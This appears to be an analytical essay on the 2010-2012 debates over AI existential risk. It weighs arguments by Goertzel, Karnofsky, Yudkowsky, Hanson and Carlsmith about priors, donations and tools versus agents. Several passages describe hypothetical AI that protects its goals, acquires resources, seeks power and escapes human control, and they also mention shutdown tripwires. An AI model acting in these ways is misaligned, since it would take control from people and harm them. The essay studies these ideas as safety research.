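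XiXiDu answered that he didn't need numbers that would survive academic review. He wanted a formula with the numbers left blank, so that people could fill in their own guesses and see how the conclusion depended on them. This answers most of the objection, because people who accept the Scary Idea are already relying on guesses, and writing them down doesn't make them any worse. Suppose one donor thinks a hard takeoff is 60% likely and another thinks it is 5% likely, and both think a takeoff would have a 90% chance of being lethal. The formula gives them risks of 54% and 4.5%. They now know that they disagree about takeoffs, and can stop arguing about whether machines would share human values.

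A better reason to be wary of such formulas is that multiplying guesses can make them look like measurements. Anissimov had told a mailing list that July to "stop taking the numbers so damn seriously" and think about subjective probability distributions. XiXiDu quoted this in a footnote and asked for the distributions.

Some people on LessWrong did not think he was asking too much. A group in southern California said it had started to build a fault tree for Unfriendly AI, a diagram engineers use to trace how small failures combine into a large one. The group planned to let readers enter their own probabilities.

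### "Read LessWrong"

One commenter in the *Ben Goertzel* thread gave a different reply, calling the argument "fairly simple". The commenter argued that humans could and would wipe out chimpanzees if they found it useful enough, and that the AI in question would be at least as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees. The commenter wasn't sure that a persuasive argument about all the risks existed, but said the blogging about rationality was meant to help readers correct their thinking until they could follow long chains of reasoning without fooling themselves, and then work out the risks on their own.

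The comparison with chimpanzees is a reason to think that a machine so far above us could destroy us if it had cause to. It doesn't show how likely anyone is to build such a machine, or how likely the machine is to have cause. The remark about debugging can't establish either likelihood. People avoid frightening conclusions, but they are also attracted to conclusions that make their own group very important. If failing to be persuaded shows that someone's thinking still has bugs, then no critic's disagreement can count against the argument.

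Goertzel had heard this reply so often that he wrote a parody of it in the comments on his blog. In it, a man from the Institute tells him that OpenCog will almost surely kill everyone. Goertzel asks why, and the man says the argument is very complex but Goertzel would understand it if he read LessWrong. Goertzel says he has read it, and asks whether anyone has presented the argument formally and systematically. The man says no, because it is very complex and nobody who understands it has had time.

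### What a reader could find in 2010

Goertzel had offered to revise his post if anyone sent him a link to a clear argument. The offer also appears in the copy that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) put on its site. Someone on LessWrong similarly asked for a single link to a "well-structured top-down argument", and other members tried to provide one.

They thought the closest thing to the argument Goertzel wanted was Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". It explains why people go wrong when they imagine an AI as a kind of human, why a machine that doesn't hate us might still use our atoms for something else, and why machine intelligence might increase very suddenly. One reader searched its 44 pages for the argument, complained that there was no index, and found the whole thing vague. That is a little harsh,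 because most of the argument's parts are there, but the reader has to put them together, and Yudkowsky didn't work out how likely the disaster was. The member who suggested the chapter named a blog post, "What I Think, If Not Why", as the next best thing, but admitted that it wouldn't do because, as its title indicates, it leaves out the reasons.

Steve Omohundro made a more definite argument in his 2008 paper "The Basic AI Drives". He reasoned that a machine with almost any goal would have reasons to improve itself, protect its goal from alteration, and acquire resources, because these would help it achieve the goal. It might therefore harm people without anyone intending it, unless its designers took precautions. This largely explains how a machine could be dangerous without being malicious. But the argument depends on the machine having goals that it pursues by acting in the world, which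 Omohundro made part of his definition of AI.

Another member recommended a two-page 2010 conference paper by Kaj Sotala, who worked with the Institute, as a good summary of why AGI could threaten human survival. Sotala corrected this description in the thread. He said the paper was about how an AGI might become more powerful than humanity, which covered one of Goertzel's four premises, and that readers could combine it with arguments like Omohundro's. Someone who did so would have learned how an AGI could overpower people and why it might try to, but would still have had to work out whether this was likely.

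The Institute had also just published an overview of its case, which impressed one commenter. XiXiDu thought the overview showed that an organisation like the Institute should exist, but he considered it a basic introduction for people who had never thought about the subject and didn't expect it to persuade anyone like Goertzel.

Chalmers's paper, which Goertzel later held up to Muehlhauser as a model, also came out in 2010. Chalmers argued that if people build a machine as intelligent as themselves, a more intelligent one will follow, and eventually one far beyond human level, unless something prevents it. He thought the consequences for humans would depend on what the machines valued, and he didn't argue that the outcome would probably be bad. The Institute could learn from the paper how to write out an argument, but Chalmers was arguing for a different conclusion.

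On October 31, 2010, a participant in the thread concluded that the document Goertzel wanted didn't exist. This was probably correct. The lack of such a document was unfair to critics, because each defender could rely on a slightly different version of the argument, and a critic who refuted one version would be told that the real argument was somewhere else.

### Why asking for money raised the standard

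XiXiDu complained that the evidence wasn't good enough to justify giving people nightmares and asking them for most of their money. Someone replied that plenty of organisations ask for money, and that XiXiDu seemed to expect more from the Institute than from other well-meaning groups.

The Institute was free to ask for donations, but asking for money involves a larger claim than giving a warning. A person who hears that AI might be dangerous can agree without giving anything up. If the speaker then asks for $100, the listener could instead give it to a mosquito-net charity, which can count the nets it hands out and estimate how many children they save. Proving that the danger is real isn't enough to deserve the $100. The speaker also has to show that her organisation will reduce the danger, and by enough to do more good than the nets would.

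One donor, who had provided more than 3% of the Institute's operating costs that year, told XiXiDu that the Institute would very likely fail. He suspected that his donations made Unfriendly AI slightly more likely, but thought they increased the chance of Friendly AI by more. He gave because he had ruled out everything else, and promised to switch if anyone showed him a better option. His reasoning makes sense if the Institute did more good than harm, but he had no way to check that. XiXiDu pointed out that the lack of competitors was also a reason to create some.

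GiveWell had already treated the danger of AI and the case for funding the Institute as separate questions. In June 2010 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote, in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but he didn't think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors. In the comments that August, he explained that most arguments for charities like this one sounded as if they would be equally good whatever the facts about the world, the plan or the staff. This is a sharp criticism, because a good reason to fund a particular team should get weaker if the team gets worse. Another commenter asked what would happen if a charity trying to prevent the end of life caused it by mistake.

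When Karnofsky interviewed the Institute's staff in February 2011, he told them he agreed with many of their most controversial views, including that Unfriendly AI could wipe out humanity and that Friendly AI would be astronomically beneficial if someone could build it first. But he doubted that this team's work would help. He had seen few achievements that impressed him, and suggested that people with unusual insight into AGI ought to be able to sell something harmless, such as better speech recognition or translation software. The staff replied that publishing generally useful knowledge about AGI could be dangerous and work directly against their mission.

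That reply is coherent, but it put donors in an awkward position, because the belief that made the Institute seem worth funding was also its reason for not producing some of the best evidence that it was competent. Karnofsky wasn't convinced that the danger outweighed the benefits, and the staff said they were still discussing it. They also had no immediate plans for more money. They were spending about $500,000 a year and raising slightly more, so they didn't need to persuade him right away.

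### Karnofsky's three objections

In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique on LessWrong, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He was now more negative and thought the Institute's argument was "both wrong and poorly argued", and that acting on it would make a catastrophe more likely. He said he had already read most of the sequences and the debate with Hanson, so telling him to read them would not answer his objections. Among others, he thanked Amodei and Alexander Kruel, who had posted as XiXiDu, for comments on his draft.

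Karnofsky objected first that a "Friendly" AGI would be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the Institute designed one, wrote what it believed was an airtight argument that the machine's goals were safe, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check the argument. The argument could contain an error, the formal definition of safety could be wrong, or the machine could misunderstand the world in some way that nobody notices until it has changed a great deal. He quoted LessWrong member Wei Dai's observation that cryptographers still make mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice.

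This objection rested on the Institute's own premises. If human values are so fragile that a small mistake is fatal, then the Institute will probably make one too. A stronger case for the danger is therefore also a reason to doubt the Institute's remedy. Its supporters could answer that a 10% chance of survival is better than none, but that only helps if there is nothing safer to try. Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his 90% figure, and Goertzel had criticized people at the Institute for much the same lack of argument.

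Karnofsky next described a kind of software he thought was safer, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows you the best one, but it doesn't drive you there. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action itself. Almost all software can run as a tool, so he thought people should expect AGI to work that way by default, and researchers could then ask it for help in making agents safe. The Institute had published hardly anything on why this wouldn't work. In a paper that people had recommended to him as the clearest recent statement of the basics, Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote that a machine that only answers questions has its own dangers. They cited other researchers who, as Karnofsky read them, had assumed that such a machine was an agent locked in a box. He also noticed that Omohundro had included goals in his definition of AI.

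This best shows why it mattered that nobody had written the argument out. Karnofsky had found a step that the Institute's writers took for granted, and he could find no defence of it. Whether AGI would stay a tool was a separate question. A systems administrator commented that when one of his programs answers a question reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible, which he thought was the natural progression. Someone else worried that people might follow a tool's long and complicated plan without understanding it, and accidentally take over the world for the tool. Yudkowsky accepted that tools might be somewhat safer than agents, but he thought a safe tool would not be much easier to design.

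The administrator's forecast was good. By 2026 the leading AI companies were selling models that work as agents, writing and running code with little supervision, though people also use them to answer questions. Karnofsky had prepared a reply to part of this. He said that programmers who rushed to release an agent to gain power would be ignoring ordinary caution, so they wouldn't stop to apply a theory of Friendliness either. In that case, he said, people should work on ways to stop the release. This may be right about reckless programmers, but it doesn't cover careful ones who build agents because agents are more useful.

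Karnofsky's last main objection was that the Institute's scenario was much more specific than it looked. He thought its theory would be useful only if AGI arrived suddenly, in a world otherwise much like today's. He expected specialised AIs to change the world first, perhaps so much that any theory written beforehand would be worthless. He had made the same point in his 2011 conversation with Jaan Tallinn, which GiveWell published. Tallinn wanted more research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it misbehaved. Karnofsky said that some of the Institute's work seemed like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use.

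He also doubted that developers could separate intelligence from friendliness. As far as he knew, the makers of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, could judge its intelligence only by checking whether it gave the answers a well-informed human would give. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up seeming irrelevant or meaningless. That is far too confident. Watson's makers rewarded it for useful answers, but that is little evidence of what a much more capable machine would do when its makers could no longer check its answers. The point about timing is stronger, because the Institute was asking people to pay for theory years before anyone knew what an AGI would look like.

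Karnofsky also raised more familiar doubts. AGI might be a long way off, it might be less powerful than the Institute expected, and it might prefer negotiating with humans to attacking them. He said that if these had been the only problems, he would have found the scenario likely enough to justify investment. So he would have accepted a weaker case for the danger than Goertzel, who asked for proof that catastrophe was "highly likely", though Karnofsky wanted a much better case for the remedy.

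### Could the Institute do the job?

The rest of the critique was about the organisation. Karnofsky thought it had few impressive endorsements for claims of such importance. Its supporters often mentioned the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but after watching both men speak, he suspected they disagreed with the Institute's specific views. The staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements that proved it. They spent much of their time on popular books and rationality training. In 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from the Institute, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

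He advised donors to withhold their money for now, partly to give the Institute a reason to improve. He still considered the prevention of human extinction a promising cause, and suggested that people who cared about it set money aside in a fund for later. He did not think that being the only group working on the problem was a good reason to support the Institute. He also offered to read up to 50,000 words in reply, as long as the Institute officially approved them. He stated who had to answer and who would judge the answer more clearly than anyone had in 2010.

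Muehlhauser saw a draft and commented that the complaints were generally either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or incorrect but not clearly answered anywhere in writing. He put the question about tools in the second group. Under the post, he listed improvements the Institute had made, such as having three or four people regularly check its bank accounts. Many came straight from a *For Dummies* guide to running a nonprofit. When he became executive director and phoned the Institute's advisors, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He said this made him want to say that the Institute had "tested every method except the method of trying". Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation.

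One reader asked how likely the Institute was to be right when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers if it had ignored basic books on management. This inference is fairly weak, because people can be bad at bookkeeping and good at mathematics. Another reader had watched several charities take years to learn the same management lessons. But donors had few other ways to test the Institute's judgement. If it had reduced the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.8%, nobody could have observed the difference.

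Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had both published longer responses by September. Muehlhauser argued that people who already put human survival first had to decide which organisation to support. He thought it was better to improve the Institute than to start a new one, because it had attracted donors and attention and had learned a lot from its mistakes. This is a reasonable argument, but Karnofsky had asked a harder question. A donor can accept that the Institute is better than a hypothetical competitor and still not know whether it reduces the risk at all.

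The Institute later produced more work that outsiders could assess. In October 2013 Karnofsky talked to its staff again, and Open Philanthropy (2013), the grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, published the notes. Yudkowsky said he needed to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps in a first draft on Facebook. A colleague was developing mathematical results from a workshop the year before. Mathematicians can check such results but can't easily tell whether the results make anyone safer. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the Institute $500,000 but said it had strong reservations about the research.

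### The written case after 2012

The argument about the danger came later. *Superintelligence* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, set it out so that critics no longer had to construct it themselves, but the book did not contain the formula XiXiDu wanted. The philosopher Toby Ord supplied the comparison with other risks in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in ten from AI, one in thirty from engineered pandemics and one in a thousand from nuclear war. He presented these as rough judgements, the only kind of numbers that people in 2010 had said were available.

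Joe Carlsmith came closest to what XiXiDu had asked for. He wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) while working for Open Philanthropy, so the donor who couldn't find a good statement of the argument in 2012 had ended up helping to pay for one. Carlsmith split the danger into six claims about the period up to 2070, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the ones before it were true:

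| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents that can plan | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe ones seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
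| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. The Scary Idea was about what would happen if people succeeded in building AGI, so a fairer comparison leaves out the first claim, which gives about 8%. An 8% chance of humans losing control over the future is alarming, but it is not "highly likely". Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

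Other people then put their own numbers into his framework, as XiXiDu had wanted. The reviewers' totals ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%. The highest came from Nate Soares, who by then was running the Institute. The wide spread confirmed Goertzel's 2010 prediction, but the exercise at least let the reviewers see which of the six claims they disagreed about.

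## Which starting probability is the neutral one?

Carlsmith's reviewers all read the same report and still disagreed enormously about the risk. People can draw very different conclusions from the same evidence because they start with different prior probabilities. A prior probability is the probability someone gives a claim before weighing the evidence at issue, and it can act as a burden of proof. If a woman tells her neighbours in London that she saw a fox in the garden, they believe her, but if she says she saw a leopard, they want a photograph. Although nobody has announced a rule about who must prove what, the neighbours considered a leopard improbable from the start, so they won't believe her without evidence.

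In 2010, each side thought the other was making the improbable claim. Goertzel's sympathisers thought it was far-fetched to predict human extinction, while the Institute's supporters thought the far-fetched prediction was that a superhuman machine would happen to care about people.

### Two meanings of "default"

In the *Ben Goertzel* thread, one member complained that Yudkowsky called an unfriendly AI "the default case" and that nobody knew what this meant. The member's best guess was that it meant whatever will most probably happen unless someone takes specific steps to avoid it. If you knock down a beehive, for example, the default is that you get stung, which you can avoid by wearing a beekeeper's suit. But by that definition, a software company's default is to ship a program that crashes. The member suspected that people liked the phrase because it was too vague for critics to attack.

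Someone replied that the comparison with software was a good one. Untested parts of programs nearly always have bugs, so an AGI whose "not killing us all" parts are untested will probably have bugs there. Another member asked why AGI shouldn't have quality control like everything else. The reply was that it should, but nobody yet knew how to check whether an AI was friendly. Someone also pointed out that a lot of released software is useless even when it runs, which people forget because the programs they use every day are the ones that turned out well.

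In all these comments, the "default" is a forecast of what happens if nobody takes precautions. Another member used the word to mean a presumption. This member thought that waiting for a proof of friendliness had essentially no chance of succeeding, so plans with some chance of a good outcome should be "the default". People should fall back on waiting for a proof only if they had "extraordinary evidence" that all the other plans were hopelessly dangerous. Someone replied that the target was so small that anything short of a proof had roughly a 0% chance of hitting it. If true, that would meet the standard, but the person who replied gave no argument for it.

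The forecast alone doesn't support the presumption, because it covers only people who take no precautions. Knocking down a beehive gets you stung by default, but you shouldn't expect someone in a beekeeper's suit to get stung. Goertzel meant to take precautions, so anyone who wanted to apply the forecast to him had to show that those precautions wouldn't work.

A donor had made the same unsupported inference that August in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* He called unfriendly AI the likely default for AGI, and compared it to the way randomly chosen matter is more likely to form useless clumps than a shiny new laptop. He was right about randomly chosen matter, but people who make laptops don't choose matter at random. The comparison shows that nobody will get a friendly AI by accident, but not whether people could make one on purpose.

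### The lottery of possible minds

The donor was repeating an argument that the Institute's writers had made for years. They imagined the space of all possible minds, of which human minds occupy a tiny part, and argued that a mind from elsewhere in that space would have no reason to want what humans want. According to Petersen's summary of Bostrom's version in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), there is "no special reason" to think a superintelligence will share our goals. That phrase implicitly puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects shared goals.

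*Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gave the fullest defence of this way of assigning the starting probability. In its example, a reporter asked a man about his chances in a new Australian lottery. "Fifty-fifty," the man said, "either I win or I don't." He gave two outcomes equal probability, when he should have counted the millions of possible combinations of balls, only one of which would win. "You won't win" is therefore an antiprediction, even though it sounds like a confident claim about the future and the man could object that nobody can prove it.

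Yudkowsky thought people make the same mistake about minds as the man with the lottery ticket. Aliens on television mostly have two arms, two legs and five fingers on each hand, so "they won't look like humans" sounds like a specific forecast, though it requires almost no knowledge of aliens. He said the same of the forecast that aliens won't have a sense of humour. By this reasoning, "the AI won't share our values" is also an antiprediction, and anyone who expects the AI to share them is making the same mistake.

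The lottery comparison is a good warning against assuming that every mind resembles ours. But we know the odds in a lottery because we know the machine tumbles the balls so that no combination has an advantage. Nobody knows of a comparable process for minds, and without one there is no obvious way to count them.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples shows how much the starting probability depends on how you count the possibilities. He argued that an AI that improves itself explosively will probably do it in less than a week or more than a century. A processor running at two billion steps a second takes about six days to perform 10^15 steps and about 160 years to perform 10^19. He measured time in powers of ten, and on that scale the range between these two figures is small. But if you measure time in years, nearly all of the range is above a century, and a takeoff within a week becomes almost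 impossible. You can't decide which scale to use by counting. Yudkowsky admitted that this was a "pretty naive" version of the argument, and added that a slow AI would lose out to a faster one anyway. A later reader noticed that only the whole statement, less than a week or more than a century, could be an antiprediction, so anyone who predicted a takeoff within a week needed some evidence.

Carl Shulman, who also wrote for the Hanson debate, objected to the example about humour. He said that traits useful to many kinds of mind will be common, and that humans probably have a good share of them. Rhyme, for example, makes a poem easier to remember for any creature whose memory links words by sound, even though it looks like a human quirk. Someone replied that a mind living alone would have no use for jokes. Both were giving reasons why a trait would or wouldn't turn up, which is more informative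 than measuring its share of an imaginary space of minds.

A member of the *Ben Goertzel* thread tried to do this for friendliness. He argued that any sufficiently intelligent machine would need empathy, because if it destroyed humans it would lose the benefits of cooperating with them forever. When someone asked how much empathy he had for a gut bacterium, he said none, since he couldn't cooperate with one. His answer helped his opponent's case, because a superintelligence might see humans the same way. Another member brought in comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still employ him, because typing takes time she could spend operating. But others pointed out that the surgeon can't take her secretary apart and use the pieces to build another surgeon. Comparative advantage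 shows only that trading with someone is better than ignoring them, and a superintelligence might do better still by using humans as raw material.

An opponent then accused the man of "privileging the hypothesis", which means singling out one possibility without evidence that favours it over the others. A detective would make this mistake by picking a name at random from the phone book and suspecting that person for lacking an alibi, when many other people in the book lack one too. The accusation was a bit unfair, because the man had given a reason, and his critics had needed the argument about surgeons and spare parts, or a similar one, to answer it.

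One member thought the Scary Idea itself privileged a hypothesis, because people who believed it had almost no evidence and were only comparing priors. A second member replied that expecting a superintelligence to pursue "our specific values" would be privileging a hypothesis, and that the Scary Idea was only that something else would probably happen. A third quoted Goertzel's definition and said there might be a lot of "wiggle room" between a machine that doesn't pursue our values and an involuntary end to the human race. The second member admitted to having described only part of the idea.

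That admission was important because "the AI won't share our exact values" leaves open a vast range of outcomes, while "the AI will kill everyone" describes only one of them. Goertzel had helped to blur the two claims. In the copy of his post at IEET, his example of a mind that isn't friendly both ignores humans and is willing to reuse their molecules, though a mind could do the first without the second.

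Defenders of the argument have ways to close the gap. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists two in its summary of the case it goes on to question: almost any goal gives a machine a reason to take control of everything, and human value is so fragile that even a machine with similar values would create a future worth practically nothing. The first could lead to extinction if the machine is powerful enough to act on that reason. The second doesn't establish extinction, since people might be alive in a future that has lost most of what they valued.

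Drawing minds at random raises a further problem, which a LessWrong commenter pointed out in 2012. Yudkowsky had spoken of the whole class of non-Friendly utility functions. A utility function is a rule for scoring outcomes, and the machine acts to get the highest score. The commenter said that if you consider every function a computer can calculate, it is a "huge stretch" to say that most of them would lead a machine to kill you. Most have nothing to do with the outside world, and a machine could maximise one of them without touching anybody. This seems right, and it weakens the Institute's case more than it may appear to, because a mind drawn at random would probably do nothing at all. Machines that pursue goals in the world are rare in that space too, and we expect to meet them only because people are trying to build them. So the argument for danger also depends on what builders do.

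### How much difference does a designer make?

Goertzel's critics had considered his usual objection that nobody proposes to pick a mind at random. One comment, which a LessWrong member quoted with approval, granted that nobody plans to build a system with no concern for human life, but said that many people assume friendliness is easy. What you can teach a mind depends on the kind of mind it is. For example, a tiger sometimes takes the arm of a keeper who has cared for it for years, just because it is hungry. Another member thought most AGI programmers underestimated how complex human values are and would settle for "hacky" solutions. A third couldn't believe that Goertzel and his colleagues would keep to the safe parts of mind space without knowing where those parts were.

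The man who had argued for empathy denied that anyone had shown friendliness to be complicated. A very short formula generates the endlessly intricate edges of the Mandelbrot set, a mathematical picture, and he suggested that a few simple laws might similarly lie behind our messy moral judgements. He didn't say what the laws were, which is a serious gap, but if he was right, a designer would have a much easier target.

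A calculation with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, shows what these people disagreed about. The theorem is simplest to use with odds. To get the updated odds, you multiply the starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose that one possible mind in a thousand is friendly, so the odds of friendliness are 1 to 999. Skilled people then try to build a friendly machine, and they test it before they trust it. If a friendly machine is 500 times as likely as an unfriendly one to be built and pass the tests, the odds become 500 to 999, which is a probability of about 33%. If it is only five times as likely, the odds become 5 to 999, and the probability is about 0.5%.

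Suppose that one of a thousand candidate machines is friendly and always gets through. In the first case, one in 500 of the unfriendly machines also gets through, so the builders end up with one friendly machine and about two unfriendly ones. In the second case, one in five of the unfriendly machines gets through, so they end up with about 200 unfriendly machines and the friendly one.

Goertzel found the premise about random minds reasonably plausible, so he could accept the starting probability in this calculation, as the Institute did. They disagreed about the ratio. Under these assumptions, the builders would need a ratio of about 1,000 to reach an even chance of a friendly machine, and about 9,000 to reach 90%. You can infer very little from a tiny starting probability until you know how good the designer is. The odds that a page of random characters makes sense are far worse than the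 starting odds here, but if you know that a literate adult wrote the page, you expect to be able to read it.

Sotala (2015) points out in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* that most concepts can't be fully described in a short sentence, so human values aren't special in that respect. If values were hard to get right only in the way that AI in general is hard, there would presumably be nothing to argue about, because anyone who could build an AGI would already have solved that kind of problem, and the ratio would be high. The people who worry claim that values are hard in some additional way. One LessWrong member instead expected friendliness to be simpler than AGI, but admitted to having no evidence for it.

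The ratio also depends on what the builders select for. AI Impacts gives the example of an advanced AI whose only objective is to maximise a company's revenue. It might make money for the company for some time before it had enough influence to pursue that goal in ways that blatantly harm society. If the company tested whether its AI was useful, this one would be as likely to pass as a friendly one. The ratio for that test would therefore be about 1, and the company would learn nothing about friendliness from a pass.

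Goertzel told Muehlhauser in January 2012 that in his practical work he defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". On that definition it doesn't matter what the goals are. If goals and intelligence are independent, learning that a machine is brilliant also has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that it is friendly. Goertzel felt that a superintelligence wouldn't have a really stupid goal, which suggests a higher ratio, but Muehlhauser told him that such goals were stupid only by Goertzel's own goals. Someone on LessWrong later observed that clever people do seem more moral on the whole, which may be why the idea that intelligence brings friendliness appeals to intellectuals. This is weak evidence about machines, though, because it comes only from humans.

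In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 post, a reader who signed as "Unknown" predicted that somebody would build a superintelligent AI without paying any attention to Friendliness, and that the world wouldn't end. Yudkowsky offered to take $10 right away and pay the reader $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if the prediction came true. The reader sent him the $10. Odds of a hundred to one suggest that Yudkowsky gave the prediction a chance of less than 1%, though he might also have liked the bet because he would have the use of the money for years, or because he hoped nobody would be so careless. Even if the odds reflect his real estimate, the bet doesn't cover builders like Goertzel, who did pay attention to Friendliness.

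In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen instead broke the forecast into steps and gave each a wide range of probabilities. For the step in which machines bootstrap themselves to greater intelligence, he thought a reasonable person would choose a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. Choosing a much higher figure would mean ignoring the possibility of a bottleneck we don't yet understand, and justifying a much lower one would require a deep insight into why bootstrapping is impossible.

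Nielsen's rule is attractive because it puts the burden of proof on anyone who is very confident, whichever way they lean. It would have required the Institute's supporters to justify their 99%, and anyone who dismissed the danger to justify their confidence too. But it can't be a general rule for finding a neutral prior, because it would forbid us to tell the Australian that he won't win the lottery. Its result also depends on the number of steps. Three steps at 0.9 each give 73%, and ten give 35%, so a sceptic can lower the highest probability the rule allows by dividing the same story into more steps.

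I know of no starting probability that both sides should have accepted as neutral. Counting possible minds gives a probability only after you choose how to count them, and even then a designer's skill can outweigh it.

### Do extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence?

In 2012 the argument about priors came up again, this time over the Institute. A commenter on Muehlhauser's reply to Karnofsky called it an extraordinary claim that one organisation was exceptionally good at using money to reduce the risk of human extinction. The commenter said that such claims require extraordinary evidence, and that this put "a huge burden" on Muehlhauser.

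Yudkowsky replied that people who use this maxim tend to confuse large consequences with improbability. Global warming has very large consequences and may call for very expensive action. But under standard physics carbon dioxide traps heat, so we should expect warming, and it would be a mistake to demand unusually strong evidence before acting. He proposed that before calling a claim extraordinary, people should ask which existing belief the evidence would have to overturn and how well supported that belief is. If human activity were not warming the planet, some physics would have to be wrong. If an AI appeared as early as 2025, improved itself and ended the world, he could think of no well-supported scientific belief that would have to be wrong. He said much the same about the Institute's gathering a team of first-rate mathematicians and solving the problem of Friendly AI.

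He was right that a claim doesn't become less likely because it matters more. A doctor who says a lump may be cancer isn't making a less probable claim than one who says it may be a cyst, just because cancer is worse. But his test is too easy to pass. A man who says he will win the lottery next Saturday is making a very improbable claim, even though his winning would break no law of physics. A claim can be improbable because it conflicts with what we know, or because it picks out one possibility among very many.

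Yudkowsky said this second problem deserved a separate discussion. He thought the Institute's claims had fewer details than its critics supposed, and that what looked like a detail was often an antiprediction. One reader disagreed and listed what had to be true for the Institute's plan to work. AI had to be able to improve itself exponentially, friendly source code had to exist, somebody had to be able to prove it was friendly, the Institute's mathematicians had to find the proof, and engineers had to use it before anyone else finished a rival machine. The reader compared the Institute to a group of humanitarians in 1910 who wanted to protect the world from new discoveries in physics. They would have had very little chance of foreseeing chain reactions and uranium enrichment, and might have done better to try to prevent the First World War.

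This list weakens the case for the remedy much more than the case for the danger. Everything on it has to go right for the Institute to save the world with a proof, but the danger requires only some of it. The same reader also found it very plausible that AI would pose a significant risk within thirty years. The Institute's claim about the threat could therefore be strong even if its claim to be able to avert it was weak.

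The reader also explained better than Yudkowsky why the claim about the Institute needed a lot of evidence. About 10% of men of a certain age and weight will have a heart attack within ten years. If a clinic says it can prevent heart attacks, and 12% of its patients have one, everybody can see that it has failed. The clinic therefore takes a risk by making the claim, which makes the claim easier to believe. A charity that says it has made extinction slightly less likely takes no such risk.

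Other readers thought the maxim was about the person making the claim. One said that people who quote it sometimes mean that a big new claim has made them suspect a scam, and they want to know why it isn't one. Another noted that humans have often been confident and wrong about matters they couldn't test, and have sometimes killed people to make sure the sun would rise. If most grand claims are false and acting on them can do great harm, it may be sensible to ask for stronger evidence as the stakes go up. This is a policy for deciding when to act, much like the high standard of proof in a criminal trial, and it doesn't require anyone to think that important claims are less likely to be true. A society that follows it will be slow to respond to the grand warnings that are correct, a drawback its defender didn't dwell on.

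The original commenter said he had never meant to appeal to the size of the consequences. He thought the claim improbable because it was false of most organisations, and so was probably false of this one. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would compare the Institute with charities that didn't claim to reduce the risk of extinction. The commenter replied that GiveWell and ordinary donors would make that comparison, and that the Institute would have to persuade them it belonged in a different group. Yudkowsky had already warned about such disputes, which he called "reference class tennis". A reference class is the group of similar past cases from which you take a starting probability. If you want a belief to look false, you can always find a class in which most beliefs are false, such as by grouping global warming with apocalyptic prophecies.

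### Tool companies and brains

Yudkowsky had already had a long dispute of this kind with Hanson. It began in November 2008 and was the debate about hard takeoff to which he later referred XiXiDu. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects their exchanges, opens with Hanson's story of an imaginary company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it is productive enough to "take over the world" by entering and dominating most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of happening.

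Hanson then gave the real case of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and who for years led a skilled team that tried to do it. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse seen in public. It would be hard to find a more promising candidate for UberTool. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs, or a single one, to do what Engelbart's team couldn't.

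Yudkowsky said that a project on this scale would have to be as big an innovation as animal or human brains, and that even farming, which Hanson counted among the great jumps in economic growth, was too small a comparison. Humans took over the world from other animals, and he thought they succeeded where Engelbart failed largely because of what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources or structure. Engelbart's mouse made his team a little more productive but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI that rewrote its own code would be changing the thing that did the thinking.

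Hanson and Yudkowsky each chose a reference class that favored his own view. Plenty of companies have used their own tools to make better tools, and none has taken over the world, so if AGI belongs with them, the prior for a hard takeoff is very low. If it belongs with the arrival of human brains, the prior is high, but Yudkowsky's class is tiny, and he chose it by looking at cases that had succeeded. A reader of his December post pointed out that bottlenose dolphins have twice the brain volume of normal dolphins, and about as much as humans, but aren't massively more powerful than other dolphins. Hanson's class is weak for a different reason, because every company in it relied on humans who thought at the same speed as their competitors.

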